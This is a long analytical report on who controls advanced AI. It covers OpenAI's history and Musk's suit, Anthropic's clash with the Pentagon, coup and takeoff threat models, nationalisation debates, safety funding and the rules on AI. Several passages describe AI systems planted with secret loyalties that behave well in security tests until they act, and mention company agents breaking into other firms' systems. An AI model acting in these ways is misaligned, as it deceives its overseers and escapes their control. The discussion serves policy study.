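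In *Our principles* (2026), Altman warned that "a small handful of companies" might control superintelligence, and said OpenAI would resist this by putting AI in as many people's hands as possible. He also wrote that AI laboratories should not make the key decisions alone. Euronews (2026) reported that earlier that month he had compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and had said the answer was for nobody to have the ring. Giving people access to a chatbot spreads some of the benefits, but it gives them no say over what the company trains next, and the company can withdraw the access.

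### Musk's lawsuit

Musk had given OpenAI $38 million. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. He wanted $134 billion and Altman's removal. The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, and on 18 May a nine-person jury found that he had sued too late. The jurors deliberated for two hours, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day.

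The jury answered only the questions about timing, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Musk called the result a technicality and announced an appeal (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality*, 2026). The judge thought there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding, which will make an appeal difficult. The verdict left OpenAI, then valued at $852 billion, free to prepare for a stock market listing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

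OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had donated without conditions, and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. That same rival had been the reason for making OpenAI a non-profit in 2015. Musk is not a neutral critic either, since he had wanted to own most of a for-profit OpenAI in 2017 and had his own AI company by the time he sued.

### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, who had been in charge of research at OpenAI, and his sister Daniela led a group of former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic in 2021. They wanted a company that put safety first. They made it a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a social mission against profit. They later designed a trust that would eventually choose most of the board and whose members would own no shares.

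Anthropic needed the same expensive computers as other AI companies, and it raised money from large investors, including Google and Amazon. On 19 November 2026 it raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. By the end of the first day, investors valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion.

Since the listing, Anthropic has had many more owners, and most of them presumably bought shares hoping it would keep up with OpenAI and Google. If its safety team wants to delay a model next year, the cost will show up in the share price. The listing doesn't show that Anthropic has given up its aims.

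### The five questions and the companies' defence

OpenAI's founders feared Google, and they responded with a non-profit structure, a charter and a profit cap that limited only OpenAI. The geneticists at Asilomar had also written rules for their own work, but they asked a public agency to apply those rules to other laboratories. OpenAI's founders instead relied on winning the race, or at least staying close to the front.

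OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and a few others each control their own models, so no single company controls AI as RCA once controlled the supply of radio tubes. All of these companies depend on investors. In 2017, Brockman and Sutskever warned their fellow founders that OpenAI could itself become the danger. But they were thinking of one man with too many votes, and worried much less about investors and employees who would have good financial reasons to oppose a cautious board.

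Whether the guard helped depends on what would have happened without it. Google might have led alone for years, as the founders feared, but it might also have moved more slowly without a rival. Several commenters on the *OpenAI email archives* think the founders made matters much worse by entering the race, and one argued that DeepMind had no real competition before then.

The companies defend themselves by arguing that if someone is going to build powerful AI, it is better for developers who care about safety to be among the leaders. OpenAI wrote in its charter that advocating for safety would not be enough and that it had to be "on the cutting edge". It has also said that its best safety research came from working with its most capable models. Anthropic was founded on much the same argument.

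This view has some merit. Anthropic disclosed its own models' break-ins and let METR publish criticism of its risk report. A company with no interest in safety would probably have done neither. It is also hard to study how a very capable model misbehaves without having one.

But acting on the first premise makes it truer. Altman started a laboratory because he thought AI was coming anyway, and the laboratory then helped to bring it about. The defence can also excuse almost any compromise, because a company can always say that it must raise more money or release a model sooner to stay ahead of someone worse. It would be more convincing if the companies had agreed in advance on when they would give up their lead. OpenAI's promise to step aside was the clearest attempt at this. Under its charter, the promise might apply once a rival had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years",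 though OpenAI would still have judged whether the rival was careful enough to deserve help.

### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

A company that controls very capable AI could do more damage than a monopolist who overcharges. Researchers use the term extreme power concentration for a very small group gaining lasting control over a country or the world. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how a few people, or even one person, might manage this once AI surpasses the best human experts at things like designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They think the likeliest culprits are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and they describe three risk factors:

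- **Loyalty to institutional leaders.** Even a dictator needs soldiers who will shoot and officials who will turn up for work, and any of them can refuse. A leader who replaced them with AI systems that obeyed only him would not need their support. Strikes would not stop him either, since AI could do the strikers' jobs. The systems' loyalty might be quite open, for example if a president insisted that military robots put his orders first.
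- **Secret loyalties.** An AI system could appear to serve the law while working for someone else, like a spy. The head of an AI company could tell the company's existing AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, without any other person knowing. That generation could pass it on to its successors. Armies and ministries might then buy these systems, which would behave perfectly in security tests until the moment came to act.
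- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or government could keep the most capable systems to themselves. They could use them to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons better than any opponent, and build up their power until they were able to take over.

The first of these is mostly a danger from governments, because they have the armies. Company leaders are best placed to create secret loyalties, because they control training. Officials and executives could both get exclusive access, and companies already have a mild form of it whenever they use a new model internally before selling it. They often have a good reason to wait, since a model that is dangerous in the wrong hands needs testing first. But delaying release for safety also extends the period when only the company's own staff can use its best model.

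All three risk factors assume that someone can make an AI system reliably loyal. In 2026 OpenAI could not keep its own agents from breaking into another company, so a chief executive who tried to plant a secret loyalty might end up with a system that served nobody, which would also be bad. Davidson and colleagues want companies to audit their models for hidden loyalties.

Their argument is about systems more capable than today's, and nobody has yet attempted a coup of this kind. Its strength is its familiar starting point, that soldiers and officials have often decided whether a coup succeeded. If they were no longer needed, they could not stop a coup by refusing to cooperate.

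### How a short lead could become a large one

Ajeya Cotra, who has also written about how hard it is to measure AI risk, asked in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) whether a company might become stronger than the government that is supposed to regulate it. Her argument goes as follows:

1. People will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI. Software developers already use it to find security flaws before attackers do, and auditors and police may soon need it too.
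2. This works as long as several companies have systems of similar ability. For the past couple of years, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another.
3. If AI begins to speed up AI research enormously, the leader could improve so fast that a gap of a few months became a huge gap in ability.
4. No rival's AI, and no ordinary institution, could then defend against the leader's. People might have to rely on Claude to protect them from Claude.
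5. If the company sold its AI to the army and police, it could make the systems loyal to its chief executive, which would be like having a government full of double agents. If it kept the AI for itself, it might develop weapons that could threaten the US military.

Simple arithmetic shows why the third step matters so much. Suppose that ability could be measured on one scale, and that every company's systems took the same time to double in ability. The ratio of the leader's ability to its rival's would then be 2 raised to the power of the lead time divided by the doubling time. With a doubling time of a year, a three-month lead would make the leader's systems about 19 percent more capable. With a doubling time of one month, the same lead would make them eight times as capable, and the rival would have to defend itself with systems one-eighth as capable as the leader's.

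Cotra says her conclusion depends on this speed, which researchers call the speed of takeoff. If AI helps with research but experiments still take weeks and new chips still take years, a few months' lead will remain a modest advantage. There is some reason to expect such limits. In 2018 Andrej Karpathy, then at Tesla, told Musk that progress in AI came mainly from computing power and data, and that anyone could quickly copy a published idea. Rivals with as many chips might therefore keep up, although a leader that expected to win would probably stop publishing. However, METR's November review suggested that AI might already be speeding up research at Anthropic, which is not itself an explosion but is what one would expect to see before one.

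OpenAI's founders had hoped that many similar systems would keep one another in check. Cotra sees the appeal of keeping several companies evenly matched, but points out that a closer race leaves each less time to make its systems safe. She would rather have outsiders review what companies train and use internally.

Even with a fast takeoff, a company would need factories and time to make weapons, and its offices and data centres would be in a country that already had an army. Officials who saw the threat coming could seize the company first. One reader, Linch, replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Nationalisation would deal with the danger from companies by giving the government control of their AI. Officials would then choose the aims that companies train into their models and decide which models to release.

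## 2023 to 2026: Governments as the source of danger

People who worried about AI developers usually asked governments to restrain the companies. From 2023 they called for a pause in training, licences for the most capable models and public bodies to test them. It became harder to treat governments only as the solution after February 2026, when the US government blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for everything the law allowed.

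### Asking governments for help

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from new technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose the pause if the companies would not agree. The signatories said that decisions about whether to risk losing control of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". They included Musk, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, but no leading company paused.

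In May 2023, Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models and withdraw licences from companies that broke its safety standards. In October, Bengio (2023) warned in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* that superhuman AI could arrive within a few years with no guarantee that people could control it, and called for action to protect democracy and human rights. The same month, President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence.

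In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. Britain and the United States also announced AI safety institutes to test companies' models. But in January 2025, on his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, and later that year both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

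These measures gave governments more information about AI companies but did little to limit what governments themselves could do with AI. Advocates had a good reason to start with government oversight of companies, since companies were building the systems and only governments could make binding rules for them.

Some people did warn about the state. Jeremy Howard, a programmer who teaches AI, argued in July 2023 that licensing AI would concentrate power in the companies and governments that held the licences. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes how political leaders, elected or not, could use AI surveillance and policing to subdue their opponents. Davidson and colleagues included heads of state among the people most likely to lead an AI-assisted coup. In October 2025, four months before the government blacklisted Anthropic, Rozenshtein argued in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*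 that human limitations had constrained every earlier growth in presidential power, and that AI would remove those limitations.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The most detailed account of the dispute is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin wrote it to explain her ruling for Anthropic, but both sides agreed on most of the facts in it.

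American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, so it had no technical way to enforce either limit.

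That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons and that existing law did not address the surveillance AI made possible. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

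The two sides also argued about the raid on 3 January in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A senior official told Axios, in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, that an Anthropic executive had asked the software company Palantir, in a way that implied disapproval, whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic flatly denied this. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to how the military had used Claude.

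On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. He threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk if it refused, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive military contracts. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin noted that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential. Biden had used the same act to make companies report their safety tests, so the government could also remove a company's own limits with a power that advocates had found useful for oversight.

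Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon made military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the demand. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced he was declaring the company a supply chain risk, and that nobody who did business with the military could do business with Anthropic. He wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives", almost the same phrase that had appeared in the 2023 letter's request for help from governments.

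OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. According to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks*, OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but kept control of its technical safeguards. Its contract restricts the "unconstrained" collection of Americans' private information and has a provision on autonomous weapons that some critics feared the Pentagon could change at will. Altman called the blacklisting "a very bad decision". When asked, he said he worried about a later dispute with the Pentagon over what was legal.

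The government kept talking to Anthropic after Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's lead negotiator, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its powerful new model. It is hard to believe that these officials thought Anthropic might sabotage the armed forces.

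### Two laws and two results

The Pentagon had based its designation on two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Law | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal trial court in California | Military procurement law of 2010 | Lin ruled for Anthropic at an early stage |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington | Supply chain security law of 2018 | The judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case |
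| 27 August | California | 2010 law | Lin set aside the designation and called the government's measures "illegal and baseless" |
| 25 September | Washington | 2018 law | The judges upheld the designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Washington | 2018 law | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

The 2010 law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a war, but Anthropic showed that it could not alter a model or shut it down after delivering it. The government then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its only remaining claim was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's criticism in the press. Lin decided that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech without first giving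 it a proper chance to respond.

The 2018 law covers manipulation by "any person". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the appeals court's majority, said the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In the majority's view, even if Anthropic could not change an old model, it would train every new one, and the Pentagon could not use old models forever. The majority also thought that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, which was not the same as punishing its opinions.

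Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, pointed out that the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and concluded that it was about deception. Anthropic, however, had stated its restrictions openly. She also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic says the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

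Henderson's warning is persuasive because every AI company shapes its models through training. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, which would be equally true of a replacement for Claude. If the ruling stands, companies may drop restrictions before officials ask them to. That would be indirect state control, though cruder than a secret order for data.

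The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former military leaders, employees of OpenAI and Google, the ACLU and EFF. EFF had also sided with technology companies against the Clipper chip. The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because the court had overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

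### Why purchased data was a sticking point

"All lawful uses" covers a great deal because agencies can buy data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, as the history of the Privacy Act shows. Anthropic wanted the contract to prohibit bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information, according to Axios, but the Pentagon refused. The ban would have covered location records, browsing histories and financial details from data brokers.

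Bang and Gallagher, in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance*, cite a *New York Times* report that Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under the main foreign surveillance law. Anthropic objected to the analysis of unclassified commercial data about Americans, which anyone can buy. A court supervises surveillance under that law, but an agency can buy data from a broker without asking a judge.

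After an agency buys the data, someone has to make sense of it. An analyst might spend days working out from one person's phone records where she worships, which doctor she sees and whether she has met a journalist. No agency has enough analysts to do this for everyone, but AI could do much of the work. Amodei wrote that it could turn scattered, harmless-looking data into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", and that the law had not caught up. Sauvik Das, who studies human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, told Bang and Gallagher that language models can also infer people's personalities and likely politics.

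Senator Ron Wyden wrote to Amodei and three of his rivals to ask whether they let government customers analyse such data. The question was sensible, but Congress was leaving companies to set limits that it could have set by law. The bill the House passed in April 2024 would have stopped agencies from buying much of this data and left Anthropic with less to argue about.

### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth argued mainly that Americans can vote out a president who misuses the armed forces, but not Amodei. By his reasoning, a company that could forbid one lawful operation because it disapproved could forbid others, and another company might have much worse judgement.

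Officials also objected on practical grounds. The senior official who spoke to Axios said it was often unclear what counted as mass surveillance or an autonomous weapon, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each case or risk Claude blocking something unexpectedly. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a meeting in December 2025 that the military could call the company in real time to request an exception. If they did, it was a poor idea, because an executive would have been helping to make an urgent military decision. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond setting its usage policy.

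Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it could do, but a much weaker reason to stop an aircraft parts maker from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

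The Pentagon also said that Anthropic was worrying about something that would not happen. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. An OpenAI spokesperson similarly told Axios that the military could use publicly available information only for authorised national security missions, under strict oversight, and not for ordinary law enforcement.

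This argument has some merit. Courts and Congress do limit domestic spying, and nothing in the public record shows that the Pentagon planned to watch the whole population with Claude. It may have rejected Anthropic's clause only because it did not want suppliers to think they could set conditions. But Parnell's statement leaves out surveillance that is legal because the government bought the data, which was the kind Anthropic had asked about. Some of the other limits are internal rules that officials can rewrite. The army also kept files on protesters in the 1960s, which is another reason to want more than an assurance.

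Even if Anthropic was right, its refusal could not protect people for long. OpenAI, Google and xAI, Musk's AI company, had already agreed to lift their usual restrictions for the Pentagon's unclassified work. By mid-February, according to the official, one of them had accepted "all lawful purposes" for classified work too. The official admitted that the others were "just behind" Claude in specialised government uses, so Anthropic's refusal probably caused some delay. A company's usage policy restricts only the customers who need that company, much as the NIH guidelines bound only laboratories that took federal money.

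### The estimates of November 2026

The dispute shows that a government will put heavy pressure on an AI company, but not how likely a government is to use AI to seize lasting power. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by the pseudonymous author nonplus, attempts to estimate this. It appeared on 26 November in the newsletter of Forethought, the research group that published the coup report, and puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent.

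Most of that risk involves a head of government. In the two most likely routes, either an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI or the elected leader of a democracy teams up with a leading AI company. Routes led by a company's leader alone add up to about 8 percent, mainly because the company's own government could notice its growing power and has the means to stop it.

The estimate is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and on researchers solving alignment. For someone who puts the chance of both at 60 percent, this part of the risk would be 0.6 × 23, or about 14 percent. Extreme power concentration might still happen in the other 40 percent of cases, but the estimate doesn't cover them. It also excludes the danger that worries Yudkowsky most, which is that AI systems will obey no one.

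The figures depend heavily on one person's judgement. Nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model built on more detailed gut estimates, and gave wide ranges. The model may make the reasoning more consistent, but it can't make up for the lack of past cases to count.

The ranking of the routes is therefore more useful than the exact percentages, though it is also uncertain. The 8 percent figure for companies depends on a government reacting in time. If one company pulled ahead as quickly as Cotra fears, officials might not understand the threat soon enough, and the figure would look too low.

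A partnership between a president and an AI company would also be hard to guard against. Rules that restrain companies might leave the president free to use their technology, and an agency restrained by its own rules might have a friendly company do the work instead. The Pentagon and Anthropic quarrelled in public, which gave judges and reporters a chance to find out what each had asked for, and far less would have come out if they had agreed.

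### Should the government own the AI companies?

A government that owned an AI company would not have to argue with it about usage terms. Altman said in early 2026 that it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, but he didn't think nationalisation was very likely "on the current trajectory". Futurism quotes the podcaster Kevin Roose, who worried that the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic was an "early dress rehearsal" for nationalisation.

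By the summer, politicians were seriously discussing public ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking half the stock of the major AI companies for a publicly owned fund (Jacobin, *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI*, 2026). Trump was considering government stakes too. In June, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, warned other executives that the momentum was with people who wanted to nationalise the companies (Fortune, 2026).

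The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders made a more conditional case in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They argue that both companies began as alternatives to unrestrained corporate AI and then gave in to the same market incentives. Anthropic's share sale in November suggests that investors have not rejected it so far.

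On 30 October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* against waiting for the markets. He called AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country could not leave "in the hands of oligarchs". He attacked a bill drafted by Anthropic that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. In loaded terms, he described this threshold for government action as permission to kill up to 50 people. His better argument is that people outside the companies can't tell whether insiders who talk about human extinction are describing a real danger or promoting their shares.

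Ackerman helped report on Edward Snowden's documents, so he knows what governments can do with other people's data. But if the November estimates are even roughly right, nationalisation would reduce the smaller risk and might increase the larger one. Nonplus thinks a company leader would probably fail because the government could stop him. If the government owned the company, the same president could command the army and decide what the most capable AI was trained to do, and no separate company could refuse.

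Opponents of nationalisation have other reasons too. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, argued that government stakes would turn a regulator into an investor, lead to cronyism, and create opportunities for propaganda that would "make George Orwell blush" (Fortune, 2026). Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) objects from the left that employers use AI to make labour cheaper and concentrate power, and that changing the owner would not change this.

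Much depends on the kind of ownership. A fund might hold shares and distribute the dividends without giving the president control over training, as long as he could not tell the fund how to vote. Full nationalisation would be closer to the Atomic Energy Commission, which kept generals from running the laboratories but let the president decide how many bombs to build.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests another arrangement, in which a coalition of democratic countries would run the first project to build AGI. Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, and the arrangement would expire after a set time so that countries could agree on something permanent. This would stop a president from controlling the project alone. But the United States has most of the leading AI companies, so an American president would have to give up a great deal to join, and the Baruch Plan failed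 partly because neither side would give up its advantage first.

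## Where AI safety's money, people and rules go

Nationalising the AI companies, or putting them under a coalition of democracies, would take years even if governments agreed to try, but donors and lawmakers have to decide now which dangers to work on. The largest AI safety grants of 2026 went to research on AI systems, and most of the new rules applied to companies. Governments' own use of AI received much less funding and regulation, although in the November estimates most of the risk of extreme power concentration came from routes involving a head of government.

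### Where the money goes

The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, writes in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to AI safety research, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The *AI safety funder bulletin* covers eleven funders, and its figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Its compiler used public grant lists, announcements and job advertisements, and often had to guess. For example, Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed $177 million in the first half of 2026, so the compiler doubled that to estimate the full year. The totals count some money twice because one funder gave it to another. The compiler put Coefficient's 2025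 grants at $400 million, $49 million more than the foundation's own figure. The bulletin leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

The largest grants give some idea of which actor AI safety funding is meant to guard against, though neither source sorts the money that way. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be misaligned. Another $10 million went towards an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Together, the three grants total about $240 million for work on AI systems.

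Funders give smaller amounts to study who controls AI. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, offered typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year. Even 20 grants at the top of that range would cost $40 million a year, about 2 percent of the bulletin's total. *New RFP on extreme power concentration* lists twelve areas Longview wanted to fund, including secret loyalties, mass surveillance and oversight of AI in government. The Future of Life Institute has also funded an index of how AI concentrates power under different kinds of government.

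A funder's interests may affect which actors it wants to restrain. The bulletin's compiler expects the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, to give $250 million in 2026. The Foundation's safety programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people, but not the power of AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the much smaller Survival and Flourishing Fund, does want to restrict developers. His priorities include liability laws and speed limits on AI.

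A broader definition of AI safety would change the totals. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations commit $500 million to curb AI developers’ influence* describes Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations that plans to spend that sum over five years. The bulletin's table leaves it out. Its $100 million a year would add substantially to the money for restraining companies, though the coalition is also concerned with subjects such as education and culture.

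Governments also pay for safety research. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history built from 323 documented events, concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but its grant records do not show this. They include $159 million from the UK's AI Security Institute and about $150 million from four other public programmes. These totals cover several years and only the individual grants the compiler could find, and together they are less than Coefficient gave in 2025. The history may still be right about the number of governments now involved.

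### Who does the work

The most detailed headcount, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff work in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. The author looked at organisations' staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made an intuitive estimate for each organisation.

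These estimates could be much too low. The author counted 30 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind, but one reader thought there were more than 40. The author also acknowledged that including people who work on safety part of the time might raise the total considerably. Another reader noticed that the author had always revised the estimates for past years upwards, and suggested that the true total might be 50 to 100 percent higher.

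At least a fifth of the people in the count worked for an AI company or a government. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta employed about 110, and the European AI Office and the British and American institutes employed about 135. Employees can study models that outsiders cannot see, but an AI company is unlikely to pay someone to investigate whether its chief executive is planning a coup, and a government institute is similarly unlikely to fund such an investigation of ministers.

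80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide for people choosing careers, says that only "a few dozen people" were working on how AI could concentrate power. If that meant 36 people, they would be about 3 percent of the AI safety headcount. They study companies as well as governments, so the number who study only governments must be smaller.

| Source of danger | Work that the counts identify | What the counts miss |
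|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Most of the 600 technical staff, and the $240 million in large grants | Company employees who work on safety part of the time |
| Misuse by users | About 21 people at specialist AI security groups | Testers who look for misuse and misalignment together, and biosecurity researchers |
| Companies | 6 people at a company watchdog and a group that supports whistleblowers | Staff of general policy institutes, and foundations outside the field |
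| Governments | Some of the few dozen people working on power concentration | Civil liberties groups, courts and legal scholars |

The categories overlap. Pause AI, a campaign group with about 20 staff in the count, wants to stop companies from training more powerful models because it fears the models. It would belong in the first row if we sorted groups by the danger they fear, and in the third if we sorted them by the actor they guard against.

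The last row probably makes the risk from governments look more neglected than it is. The ACLU and EFF were fighting government surveillance long before most AI safety groups existed, and both supported Anthropic in court. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that many people work on concentrated power in general. Far fewer have asked what happens when a president no longer needs soldiers or officials to agree with him.

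### Whom the rules bind

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the widest reach of the main rules. It applies to companies that supply AI in Europe, wherever they are based, and to most public bodies that use it, including the police. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

But the act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private company runs it. This exclusion depends on the use, so if a police force adopted a system built for the army, the act would cover it. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member countries, which gave lawmakers a legal reason for the exclusion.

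The act also excludes AI developed solely for scientific research, and most research and testing before a product goes on sale. The second exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so lawyers could argue over whether it protects a company like OpenAI, whose supposedly isolated test reached Hugging Face's servers.

California passed the leading US state law on AI safety in September 2025. Developers of the largest models must publish information about them and report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. A data theft that hurt nobody might therefore fall outside much of the law. New York's governor signed a similar law,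 the RAISE Act, that December.

California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". A state has little power to regulate federal agencies anyway, so only Congress could fill this gap, as was also true for the private laboratories that the NIH guidelines didn't cover.

The companies' own frameworks cover even less. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published rules for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, and for adding safeguards if it could. The frameworks also cover models that might speed up AI research or evade control. A company can rewrite its own framework, and in April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The frameworks cover misuse by customers much more than misuse by a chief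 executive. Longview listed company policies against power concentration among the work it wanted to fund.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Whom or what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that supply AI in the EU, and most public bodies that use it | Purely military and national security uses, scientific research and most testing before sale |
| California's 2025 law | Developers of the largest models, with stricter duties for those with high revenue | Smaller models and lawful federal activity |
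| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Other developers, and the government's own use of AI |
| Company frameworks | The company that wrote each one | Everyone else |

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

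1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator checks the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts.

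The accord therefore covers training as well as finished products, and in that respect is broader than the EU's act. But it created no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Amodei said it was only a start.

The companies' commitments had no dates at first. In December they agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They also agreed to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and to aim for a meeting of the board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract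 with one.

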